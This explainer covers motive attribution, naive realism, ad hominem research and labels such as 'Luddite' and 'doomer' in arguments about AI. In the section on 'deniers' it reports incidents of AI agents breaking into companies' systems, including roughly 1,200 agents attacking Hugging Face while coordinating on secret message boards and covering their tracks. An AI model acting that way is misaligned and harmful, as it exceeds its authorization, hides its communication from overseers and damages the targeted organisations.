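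Coxon's resignation may allow a better test, because it increased attention to AI suddenly. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the issue gained more importance to the public in a week than in the previous year. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and grants on biased decisions, working conditions or data centers in the months before and after September 8. If those numbers fell while the numbers for loss of control rose, the critics would have evidence of distraction that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If both rose, the warnings may have helped the causes that critics say they crowd out.

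## Why do people assume bad motives, and does the accusation persuade?

Mara told Tom that he just wanted to sell AI, without asking why he thought a machine's picture could be art. He may have held that opinion before he took the job. Psychologists have studied why people attribute disagreement to bad motives, mostly in conflicts over abortion, party politics and territory. Others have tested whether such accusations change what an audience believes.

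### Naive realism

Naive realism is the belief that one sees the facts plainly, so people who disagree must be ignorant or biased. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes how this belief leads people to suspect each other. They expect any reasonable person with the same information to reach the same conclusion. Because they think the facts support their own view, they explain disagreement by looking for a cause in the other person. In politics they can blame many things, including self-interest, pressure from friends and brainwashing by the media.

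They seldom explain their own opinions like this, partly because they check themselves for bias by looking inward. If Tom asks himself whether his salary affects what he thinks of generated pictures, he will probably find only his reasons, because biases usually go unnoticed by the people who have them. Pronin and colleagues argue that people trust their own self-examination but give much less weight to what others report from theirs. Tom would therefore feel sure he was impartial, and Mara would have no reason to believe him.

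*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) reports one of the founding experiments on how opponents misjudge each other, run in 1989 with 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students from campus groups. The students read six stories about women who had decided to have an abortion, for example after a rape or because a pregnancy threatened a career. They rated their sympathy for each woman, then guessed how typical students on each side would answer. The pro-choice students were more sympathetic by 2.0 points on average, but they had expected a gap of 3.3 points, and the pro-life students had expected 3.7. Both groups also misjudged their own side. Pro-life students, for example, felt more sympathy than they thought pro-life students typically did.

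False polarization is the mistaken belief that two sides are further apart, or more hostile, than they are. Robinson and colleagues also found that students thought ideology had influenced them less than it had influenced people on either side, including their own. In a second study, about an incident of racial violence, people who supported neither side overestimated the gap too. Someone with no opinion about AI could probably make the same mistake after reading about the "AI wars".

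Lee Ross, who worked on both papers, tested the link to bias more directly in an experiment that Nautilus describes. Students read questionnaires that other students had filled in. They thought the students who agreed with them had reasoned their way to their views, and those who disagreed had gone wrong somehow.

People who disagree do sometimes lack information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of 111 surveyed AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. A safety researcher who suspected that a colleague didn't know this argument would often be right. But 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of those who hadn't heard the term must have shared the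 concern, and the researcher would do better to ask the colleague than to assume.

### Our love, their hatred

Motive attribution means explaining what people say or do by a motive that the observer assigns to them. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, found that people in a conflict tend to think their own side acts out of love for its members and the other side acts out of hatred. They ran five studies with 995 Israelis, 1,266 Palestinians and, according to their abstract, 661 Americans. (The two American samples add up to 616, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

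In the first study, 285 Democrats and Republicans rated why a party engages in conflict with its opponents. Each person was randomly assigned to rate their own party or the other one. The love score averaged ratings of empathy, compassion and kindness toward the party's own people, and the hate score averaged ratings of dislike, indifference and hatred toward the opposing party. In the next two studies, interviewers asked Israelis and Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets from it. These participants rated both sides.

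| Who gave the ratings | Scale | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Americans | 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 1 to 4 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 1 to 4 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups rated their own side higher on love and the other side higher on hate, though the Palestinians saw little difference between love and hate as motives for their own side. The contrast was starker when participants had to choose one motive. Waytz and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that 72% of Israelis thought Israelis supported the bombing mainly out of love for Israel, while 83% of Palestinians thought Israelis supported it mainly out of hatred.

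These numbers don't show who is right. People may describe their own side too kindly, so the truth could lie between the two accounts. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not necessarily an error.

In the fourth study, with another 498 Israelis, those who saw Palestinians as acting more out of hate than love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23), less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15), and more likely to think that Palestinians could never really change (0.27). The links are real but weak, since a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in willingness to negotiate. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who already opposes a deal may find it convenient to think the other side hateful. Having some participants first imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks, or how one grieves for a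 loved one, made no difference to the motives they attributed to Palestinians.

### A prize for accuracy

In the fifth study, a small prize did change the ratings. After 331 Democrats and Republicans had rated their own party, the researchers told about half of them that whoever's ratings of the other party came closest to that party's ratings of itself would win $12. People without this offer gave the other party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. Those with the offer gave it 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love, rating love as the stronger motive.

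They also became slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement (3.52 against 3.14) and a little less inclined to think the other party could never change. But they weren't significantly more willing to negotiate or more likely to expect a result good for both parties. This is disappointing, because the hope was that kinder views of the other side would lead to compromise.

The offer also changed the question. To win, people had to predict how their opponents would describe themselves, and a Democrat could easily think that Republicans are hateful and still predict that they would claim to be compassionate. The rise in optimism suggests that some people's views really did soften, but it was too small to settle the matter. At the least, people were able to give their opponents' own account of themselves when they had a reason to. A person arguing about AI in public seldom has one. (Programs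 that correct false beliefs about the other side try to produce a similar change by giving people the facts.)

The basic asymmetry has held up where others have tested it. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) found it among 635 American partisans in 2018 and another 641 in 2019, and again when they questioned 500 of the second group three months later. They knew of no earlier replication. People who felt more threatened by the other party saw its motives as worse, but didn't see their own party's motives as any better. The researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance, and because they measured the feeling of threat without trying to change it, they can't say whether it causes the suspicion.

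### Attacking the scientist or the evidence

Walton's Bob wanted listeners to trust Wilma less because she ran a coal company. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how well such attacks work, first on 439 students and then on 199 American adults who were more varied in age and background. Participants read claims that the researchers had made up or chosen because few people would know about them. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

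Each participant saw six of these claims alone and six with an added sentence attacking the evidence, the scientist or both. For Dr. Martinez's claim, the sentence attacking the evidence said that his study had no control group. The sentence attacking both said that investigators had caught him making up data for that study. The other four attacked only him, saying that he had made up data for an earlier paper, that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, that his university had very low standards, or that colleagues thought him sloppy.

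Participants then rated the truth of the claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how far each attack moved people away from the claim, compared with its average rating without an attack. The effect size in brackets is that shift divided by its standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

| Attack | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
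| Made up data for this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Made up data for an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Degree from a weak university | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sloppy researcher | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

A conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as fraud or a flaw in the evidence did. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the person alone to do less damage, but the differences between the first four rows were not statistically significant in either experiment. Attacks on competence had no significant effect, which is odd because a sloppy researcher's results are also unreliable. Participants apparently cared more about Dr. Martinez's honesty than his competence.

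It was reasonable for participants to react to the consultancy, since they had only Dr. Martinez's word for the claim and couldn't check it. Raising a motive is fair in that situation. But they should have reacted more strongly to the news that he had invented his data, because invented data support nothing, while a paid consultant may still have run a sound study. One explanation is that any serious doubt was enough to make people neutral, so a worse accusation had no further effect. The ratings fit this explanation. For one claim, the average rating without an attack was 3.03, only slightly favorable, so a shift of about half a point would have brought it to the middle of the scale.

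The experiment by Barnes and colleagues favored the attacker. Participants had no earlier opinion about the foot powder, they read the accusations as established facts, and Dr. Martinez had no chance to reply. Some participants may also not have understood why a control group matters, which would make the attack on the evidence look weaker than it is.

Later experiments suggest that answering the claim works better than accusing its source. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) gave 292 people invented news articles, most of which contained a false claim, and measured how much people relied on the claim on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.87 when nobody challenged the claim and 4.11 when the article left it out. It fell to 5.17 when the article revealed the source's conflict of interest, 4.62 when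 somebody corrected the claim, and 4.17 when the article did both. The accusation removed about 60% of the claim's influence, and the correction about 80%. Both effects were probably overstated, because the articles also told readers to disregard the claim.

Ecker and colleagues avoided political topics, but they mention an earlier study of a more heated topic that had less encouraging results. Correcting false claims about COVID-19 reduced people's misperceptions, but discrediting the opponents of vaccination who spread such claims did not. Accusations may work best on people who haven't yet taken a side.

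### Testing the accusation on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on accusations of motive in the AI debate itself. Researchers could test their effect by showing people the same warning from an AI executive with a note about the executive's shares, an objection to the argument, or neither. They would also need to repeat the experiment with a warning from a critic whose income depends on criticizing AI.

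In the nearest existing experiment, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economics with ChatGPT. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to change their mind over three rounds. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

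The accusation reduced ChatGPT's influence, but most of that influence remained. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought that people might stop listening to a source they distrusted. ChatGPT's instructions didn't mention the warning, so it had no accusation to answer unless a participant brought one up. A person accused of bias would probably have defended themselves, and the conversation might then have moved away from the economics.

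### From parties and wars to AI camps

Naive realism probably applies to arguments about AI with little change, since it requires only that two people disagree and each feels sure of the facts. The results of the experiments on accusations should also carry over fairly well, at least to people new to the subject, because they can't check what happens inside an AI laboratory, just as Barnes's participants couldn't check the foot powder.

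The asymmetry between love and hate is harder to apply to the AI debate, where people accuse each other of greed, ambition or ideology far more than of hatred. Waytz and colleagues didn't ask about those motives. A reasonable guess from the earlier findings is that each camp thinks it is protecting people and the other is protecting its income, but the size of any such gap is unknown.

AI camps are also newer and looser than parties or nations. A person can worry about both extinction and data centers without betraying anyone. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* compared rival football fans with supporters of political parties and found that people's willingness to hurt the other group depended on how hostile the groups already were and on whether their conflict was moral. The AI camps have little history of hostility, but they do argue about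 exploitation and human extinction, which are moral questions.

Some online communities already resemble political parties. Of the 21 Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues classed as polarized over AI, 15 were against it, four were for it and two were mixed. A regular in one of the 15 may see AI's supporters much as a Democrat sees Republicans, though most people who use a chatbot at work belong to no camp. Feeling threatened may matter more than belonging to a camp. An illustrator who expects to lose her living, or a researcher who expects everyone to die, has more reason than many voters to feel threatened by the other side. If Hughes and Stewart's finding applies to them, they will also be quicker to suspect the other side's motives.

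### A cheap way to answer an argument

Mara needed only to know where Tom worked to accuse him of wanting to sell AI, whereas answering his figures on job adverts would have taken evidence about freelance commissions, which is hard to find. Fradera (2018) points out in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques* that critics can allege a conflict of interest fairly easily, and suggests that opponents of vaccination do it so often because it works. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites claim that medicine is full of such conflicts.

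The accusation also lets the speaker avoid a technical argument that they might lose. A critic who says that a language model can't have goals has to explain what a goal is, and may meet somebody who knows more about it. Saying that Amodei wants to sell shares takes no knowledge of language models, and Amodei can't prove that he isn't thinking about the shares. If an audience finds the two objections about equally convincing, the accusation is much less work. The speaker needn't be cynical to choose it, because anyone who thinks the facts are plain will sincerely wonder what else could explain the disagreement.

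An accusation can also make people doubt what its target says next. In a second experiment with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues asked how much participants would believe new claims from the same source. For a person with a conflict of interest, the average rating fell from 5.86 to 4.60 out of 10. If Mara convinces onlookers that Tom just wants to sell AI, they may also doubt him when he brings better figures on illustrators' jobs, even if the figures show that she was right.

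## What do labels such as Luddite and doomer do to an argument?

Tom ended by calling Mara a Luddite, without saying which of her claims was wrong. Onlookers had to guess whether he meant that she feared computers, couldn't use them or stood in the way of progress. The insult was odd because the original Luddites, like Mara, were worried about their pay.

### The machine-breakers

In 1811 textile workers around Nottingham began smashing the frames on which they knitted stockings. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, a leader who may be a figure of folklore, as Fortune (2023) notes. The attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire and recurred until 1816. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, far more than Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808.

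The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The machine breakers* (1952) that the Midlands Luddites were not especially hostile to machinery. They broke old knitting frames as well as new ones to force employers to concede on wages, a method he called "collective bargaining by riot". An ordinary strike was hard to organize because knitters worked in scattered villages without strike funds, and most firms controlled them by renting them their frames. Breaking the frames stopped anyone from taking the strikers' places. The knitters had few legal alternatives because Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* lists some of their demands, including minimum wages and limits on hiring people who hadn't served an apprenticeship.

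Other workers did attack machines because the machines replaced them, though Hobsbawm thought even they were selective. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers mostly accepted the power press but fought later typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them. The cloth finishers of Wiltshire and Yorkshire, whose skilled work a machine could do, were more hostile. Some of the Luddites' modern defenders say the Luddites weren't against technology, which was true in Nottingham but less true in Yorkshire.

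Hobsbawm set out to defend the early labor movement against historians who thought it foolish, which is a reason to check his examples. Later research on English machine-breaking broadly supports him. He also doubted that machine-breaking always failed. After farm laborers wrecked threshing machines in 1830, the machines never returned on the old scale. In 2023 a Semafor reporter predicted that bans on AI would succeed about as well as the Luddites had, meaning that the bans would fail, but other machine-breakers had more success than the Luddites.

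### From knitters to people who can't find the emojis

People kept using the word "Luddite" after the dispute over wages ended. In a 1959 lecture, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", meaning that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution. Merriam-Webster's *Luddite* (2022) defines the word as someone opposed to change, especially technological change. Fortune notes that people also use it for incompetence, as when someone who can't send an emoji calls himself a Luddite. That sense doesn't fit the original knitters, who had trained for years and controlled their own working day, according to NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026).

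In May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy urged graduates at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency. He complained that the economy rewards companies for making profits efficiently, regardless of how they treat their workers. A Luddite knitter in Nottingham might have made much the same complaint, but Murphy said, "I'm not a Luddite." Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) quotes the speech as proof of how well a long smear campaign against the Luddites has worked.

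Some critics of AI now call themselves Luddites. The technology journalist Brian Merchant recalls in 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine* that critical reporting on the industry drew "charges of being Luddites", which made him curious about the original Luddites and led him to write their history. Bateman and Merchant (2026), in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, present AI as the latest tool that employers use to weaken workers' position. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* makes a similar comparison, saying that the Luddites feared the people who controlled the new machines more than the machines themselves.

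The Luddite Club uses the name differently. According to The Nation (2026), it began as a high school organization and has grown into an international movement, and its members are best known for giving up smartphones. So a proud Luddite may be someone who bargains over who gains from a technology or someone who refuses to carry it. Mara could be the first kind and still draw all her covers on a tablet.

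### Doomers

"Doomer" is much newer than "Luddite". In the 2000s, people in online forums about oil running out used it for those who expected civilization to collapse. In 2018 it became the name of a cartoon of a gloomy young man with a cigarette. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it spread as a word for people who think AI may kill everyone. It also rhymes with "boomer", which was already a taunt.

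Many of those people dislike the word. One complaint is that it's unclear how worried a person has to be to count as a doomer. Some people reserve the word for those who put the chance of disaster above about 80%, while others apply it to anyone who takes the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10%, could be a doomer in the second sense but not the first. So could over half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey that Alexander cited, though most of them have probably never called themselves doomers.

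Another complaint about "doomer" is that it treats a forecast as part of someone's identity. Someone who gives a 60% chance of disaster can lower it to 30% after seeing better evidence, but if that person is known as a doomer, the change looks like disloyalty. The investor Paul Graham argued in a 2009 essay, *Keep Your Identity Small*, that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. His claim is too strong, since people do sometimes change religion or party, but it describes a real problem with naming people after their predictions.

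"Doom" also suggests giving up, although many people called doomers work to prevent the disaster. In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, uses the word for the feeling that nobody can resist the spread of chatbots, rather than for extinction. She urges readers to resist anyway.

It is hard to find a better word than "doomer". "AI pessimist" sounds kinder, but its opposite, "AI optimist", could describe someone who expects a treaty to stop superintelligence from ever being built, or someone who expects AI to replace humanity and looks forward to it. A few people are happy with "doomer", such as Liron Shapira, an investor who thinks the danger is severe and hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*.

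### Decels, bros, TESCREALists and deniers

Accelerationists call people who want to slow AI down "decels", short for decelerationists. The word covers both a campaigner for a global treaty on superintelligence and a resident who doesn't want a data center at the end of the road. The resident may not care how fast AI develops elsewhere.

"AI bro" and "tech bro" describe a type of man and leave out his opinions. Devlin writes that "a battle with the tech bros" seems doomed, because they have the money and nobody regulates them. Replacing "tech bros" with "companies" would preserve the point and improve it, because a reader can check how much money a company has.

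"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that these movements share members and ideas and go back to twentieth-century eugenics. Historians can test that claim. But the acronym is a poor description of a living person, because it covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Readers therefore can't infer someone's position on the main question of AI policy from the label "TESCREAList".

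People who worry about AI use labels too, such as "denier." In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) lists incidents from one summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. In one, about 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, coordinating on secret message boards and trying to cover their tracks. Anyone who says that AI agents never act outside their makers' control is denying something that happened. But "denier" also recalls people who deny the Holocaust or climate change, where the evidence is overwhelming. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so calling one side deniers assumes the answer.

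### What people use labels for

People use labels to summarize a position, predict a person's other views, show their own side, and avoid answering an argument. A single label can do all four, which is partly why people find labels hard to give up.

Euronews summarized the debate in three words with the headline "Doomers vs boosters". Readers learn that some people expect disaster and others expect great benefits, but the headline, like AFP's guide, leaves out the critics of present harms.

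Labels such as "Luddite" lead readers to predict a person's other views. Merriam-Webster quotes an example from *Education Week* about an English teacher with more than 25 years' experience: "Beasley is no Luddite." The article then says that she taught online before the pandemic. The reporter evidently expected readers to assume that a veteran teacher with doubts about one technology would dislike the rest, and wanted to stop them. Such guesses are often reasonable. A self-described accelerationist, for example, probably opposes a pause in AI development. But views on AI cut across the camps, as Bristow and colleagues pointed out, so these guesses are probably wrong more often than guesses based on "Democrat" or "Republican".

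When Murphy said "I'm not a Luddite", he reassured people who like technology that he was still one of them, but he added nothing to his case against efficiency. He also conceded that a Luddite wouldn't have deserved a hearing.

The phrase "doomer cult", which Johnston found in posts attacking effective altruists, gives people an excuse not to answer their arguments. People don't usually debate a cult, and they treat its members' reasons as symptoms. English Plus Podcast's *Who Gets to Be Called a Luddite?* describes a typical case, in which someone at a meeting objects to a new technology and a senior colleague replies, "Don't be such a Luddite." The discussion then turns to what's wrong with the person who objected, and if she objects again, she seems to confirm the charge. Tom used the word in the same way, though he had better replies available, such as asking Mara how she knew that publishers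 had switched to generators.

### Protecting an identity

A label also links a claim to a group, which may affect whether listeners believe it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for the tendency to accept or reject factual claims based on whether they fit the outlook of one's own group. He thinks this tendency can benefit a person, because one voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but could lose them friends if their group rejects it.

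In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed Americans a picture and résumé of an invented scientist with excellent qualifications, along with an extract from his book. When he wrote that climate change was real and dangerous, 88% of people with egalitarian, communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical, individualist values. When he played down the danger, the second group trusted him more than the first group did.

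*They Saw a Protest* (2012), by Kahan and other colleagues, comes closer to testing a label. Participants watched the same video of a demonstration. Some thought they were watching opponents of abortion outside a clinic, and others thought they were watching opponents of the ban on openly gay soldiers outside a military recruitment center. Participants who sympathized with the cause tended to see peaceful speech, while the rest tended to see protesters blocking and threatening passers-by.

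Kahan's best-known experiment, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), used a small table of results. One version showed how patients with a rash fared with and without a new skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants didn't see the last column. Many noticed that 223 was the biggest number and concluded that the cream worked, although patients did better without it. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Kahan and colleagues then gave other participants the same figures, presented as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Partisans with weak numerical skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the correct answer suited their politics,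 and those with strong skills were 45 points more likely. The experimenters concluded that people with strong numerical skills use them to defend their side.

That conclusion has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. Such experiments are also hard to interpret, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) pointed out, because people on opposite sides of politics start with different beliefs as well as different loyalties. Someone who has read for years that gun bans work has a good reason to check a table suggesting that they don't, whether or not they belong to a group.

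Something similar may be true of arguments about AI. A researcher who has long worried about extinction may doubt a reassuring study out of loyalty to other worried people or out of ordinary caution about a surprising result. An opponent who calls this doubt doomerism has assumed that the reason is loyalty.

### When AI becomes a matter of right and wrong

Moralization turns a preference or a practical question into a question of right and wrong. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues conclude from four studies that many opponents of AI have come to see it as a moral issue. The first study measured moral language in about 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified food, and it surged after the releases of ChatGPT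 and the image generator DALL-E.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed each use. Most opponents said that their view wouldn't change if the benefits grew and the risks shrank, that using AI this way a little was as wrong as doing it a lot, and that it was wrong for everyone everywhere. Psychologists treat such answers as signs of moral conviction. In an early version of the paper, this insensitivity to risks and benefits was typical of opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI, three of the four cases.

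A single underlying attitude also explained people's answers better than separate concerns about each use did. Someone who objects to AI art more than most people do will probably also object more than most to a chatbot that gives legal advice. The range from 6% to 44% suggests that people still find some uses worse than others, and *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) also found that moral judgments differ greatly from one application to another.

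In the last study, the researchers gave earlier participants a grading task 75 and 573 days later in which AI would have helped them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralizing AI in the earlier survey. This doesn't prove that moral conviction caused the difference, since people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it.

The most important finding for public argument is that moralizers mostly gave practical reasons. If somebody objects to AI's water use, then to its mistakes when the water figures turn out to be small, and then to the loss of human craft, perhaps none of these objections was what their view depended on. Mara's jump from commissions to art could be an example. In his summary for a June 2026 talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht blames moralization for making people "treat an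 empirical question as a settled verdict". *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a related charge against professional ethicists, arguing that people evolved to see moral violations in situations that merely upset them, and that they often find their reasons afterward.

But Mara could have three objections, in which case refuting one leaves two. She may also be right not to care about the benefits. If she thinks a company took her drawings without permission, she needn't change her mind because its pictures are good, just as an opponent of child labor needn't reconsider because the shirts are cheap. Some survey respondents may also have kept their position because they didn't believe AI would ever become so beneficial. The early version of the paper said the results supported the idea that moral attitudes come first and the reasons later. Surveys of this kind can't establish that order,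 and later summaries omit the claim.

Enthusiasts moralize AI as well. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and a person who believes that is unlikely to be moved by a study of illustrators' incomes. Calling someone a "moralizer" can also be a way to avoid answering them. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Inzlicht wrote that "otherwise smart people lose their minds" when someone praises AI. This may describe some of his colleagues fairly, but it doesn't answer their arguments. Introducing her follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), he says that moralizers are a minority and that the essay considers whether their position could be reasonable.

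### Does a label change how people judge an argument?

There seem to be no experiments on the labels "Luddite" and "doomer", so the best evidence comes from other labels. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), the psychologist Michael Wood found that calling claims "conspiracy theories" did not make them less believable, though he had expected it to. In one experiment, 150 people judged a list of claims described as either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In the other, 802 people read an invented news story about either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories". Wood suggested that people may have heard the phrase so often, and about such ordinary suspicions, that it has lost its force. "Doomer" might be losing its force too, now that people apply it to anyone from Yudkowsky to a worried parent.

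Party labels have a much stronger effect. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen had students judge a generous or a harsh welfare program. When he told them which party supported it, they followed their own party almost regardless of what the program offered, and believed they had judged it on its merits. The label "illegal" also affects judgment. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research in which people judged the same act to be more wrong if it broke the law, even when the person who did it didn't know about the law. People could learn from these labels what their allies thought or what society had forbidden, but they learn much less from a stranger's insult.

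Stereotyping a speaker can also reduce their influence. In *The ironic impact of activists* (2013), Bashir and colleagues gave people an article urging them to live more sustainably. Readers were less motivated to do so if the writer came across as a typical environmentalist, who organized rallies outside laboratories, than if the writer held fundraisers or had no stated link to the movement. The experiment measured readers' motivation, not whether they thought the argument was sound. Still, it suggests that Tom could make Mara less persuasive by getting people to see her as a typical Luddite.

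The effect on the person being labeled is probably worse. *Online meat-shaming may do little to change minds, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on telling people online that they eat meat because they don't care about the planet. People accused of this tended to become defensive, and more so when a stranger sent the criticism privately than when it appeared as a public comment. The research was about meat rather than AI, but "you just don't care about artists" is a very similar accusation.

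A direct test of such labels in arguments about AI would be cheap. Researchers could give everyone the same article about the risk of losing control of AI, but introduce its writer to different groups as a doomer, as a safety researcher, or by name only. They could then ask readers how strong the argument was and, separately, how much they liked the writer. The sample would need to include people like Tom and people like Mara, since the same label might put off one and attract the other.

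### Names worth using

People need names for groups. A reporter can't write "people who think AI may cause human extinction and want to slow its development" in every sentence, and a researcher can't count a group's members without deciding who belongs to it. A name also helps scattered people act together. In *The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word* (Thomas, 2026), Ludd's ghost boasts that factory owners shook when they received letters signed by "General Ludd". The signature was useful because anyone could use it. A hostile origin doesn't have to ruin a word, either. The *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" to belittle campaigners for the vote, who then put the word on the cover of their own newspaper.

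The name a group chooses for itself is usually the safest one to use, but others may reasonably object to it, and it can be applied too widely. Safety researchers chose their name, yet Bristow and colleagues had good reason to object to it. Accelerationists are free to use theirs, but applying it to everyone who enjoys a chatbot would be misleading.

A label is more useful if it identifies a claim that the person would recognize as theirs. "AI risk skeptic" does this because it identifies what the person doubts without implying that the doubt is unreasonable. "Denier" does imply that. "Bro" doesn't identify a claim at all. "Doomer" could be acceptable for someone like Shapira, who has more or less adopted it, but it would poorly describe a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance. A label should also stop applying when the person changes their mind. If a "pause supporter" stops supporting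 a pause, the label no longer fits, and nobody needs to ask whether she ever truly belonged to a group.

Even a fair label can be dismissive if the speaker says nothing more. If Tom had said, "You're a Luddite, in the sense that you want a say in how publishers use these machines, and I think that would only send the work abroad," Mara could have agreed with the description and asked for evidence that the work would go abroad.

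## How common are attacks on people in arguments about AI?

Researchers have found personal attacks in as few as one in 500 posts in online debates and as many as nearly a third, depending on the site. It's easy to find people on Reddit calling each other Luddites and AI bros, but these examples don't show how often it happens. The largest count for arguments about AI also comes from Reddit, where users post in communities called subreddits, each with its own subject, rules and moderators.

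### Counting insults on Reddit

Zhang and colleagues classed 30.0% of posts as toxic in communities devoted to the dispute over AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. They started with 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and mid-June 2026. Twenty-one of the subreddits, such as r/antiai, r/DefendingAIArt and r/aiwars, exist to oppose AI, support it or argue about it. The other four, which include r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, are large communities for general AI discussion.

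The percentages are based on 335,645 posts, about a third of the total, because Zhang and colleagues dropped deleted posts and any with fewer than five words below the title. Almost half of the posts in the 21 polarized communities had no text below the title, so the count would usually have missed cartoons mocking AI artists or their critics.

A post counted as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make readers leave the discussion. Each toxic post was also labeled with one main target: AI systems, AI companies, people who support AI, people who oppose it, institutions such as schools and platforms, or something else. Harsh criticism of a company counted as toxic only if it became insulting. For example, "AI enthusiasts are disgusting ableists" was toxic, but a complaint that ChatGPT can't do a schoolchild's arithmetic was not.

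Three of the researchers independently labeled 766 posts by hand, then discussed their disagreements. Before that discussion, their agreement on toxicity in the polarized communities was 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They then tested eight language models and two simpler programs against these labels, and chose GPT-5.4-mini to label everything else. The model flagged 88 of the 112 posts that the researchers considered toxic and 32 of the 654 that they considered harmless. It often missed sarcasm and sometimes misclassified swearing at a company as abuse.

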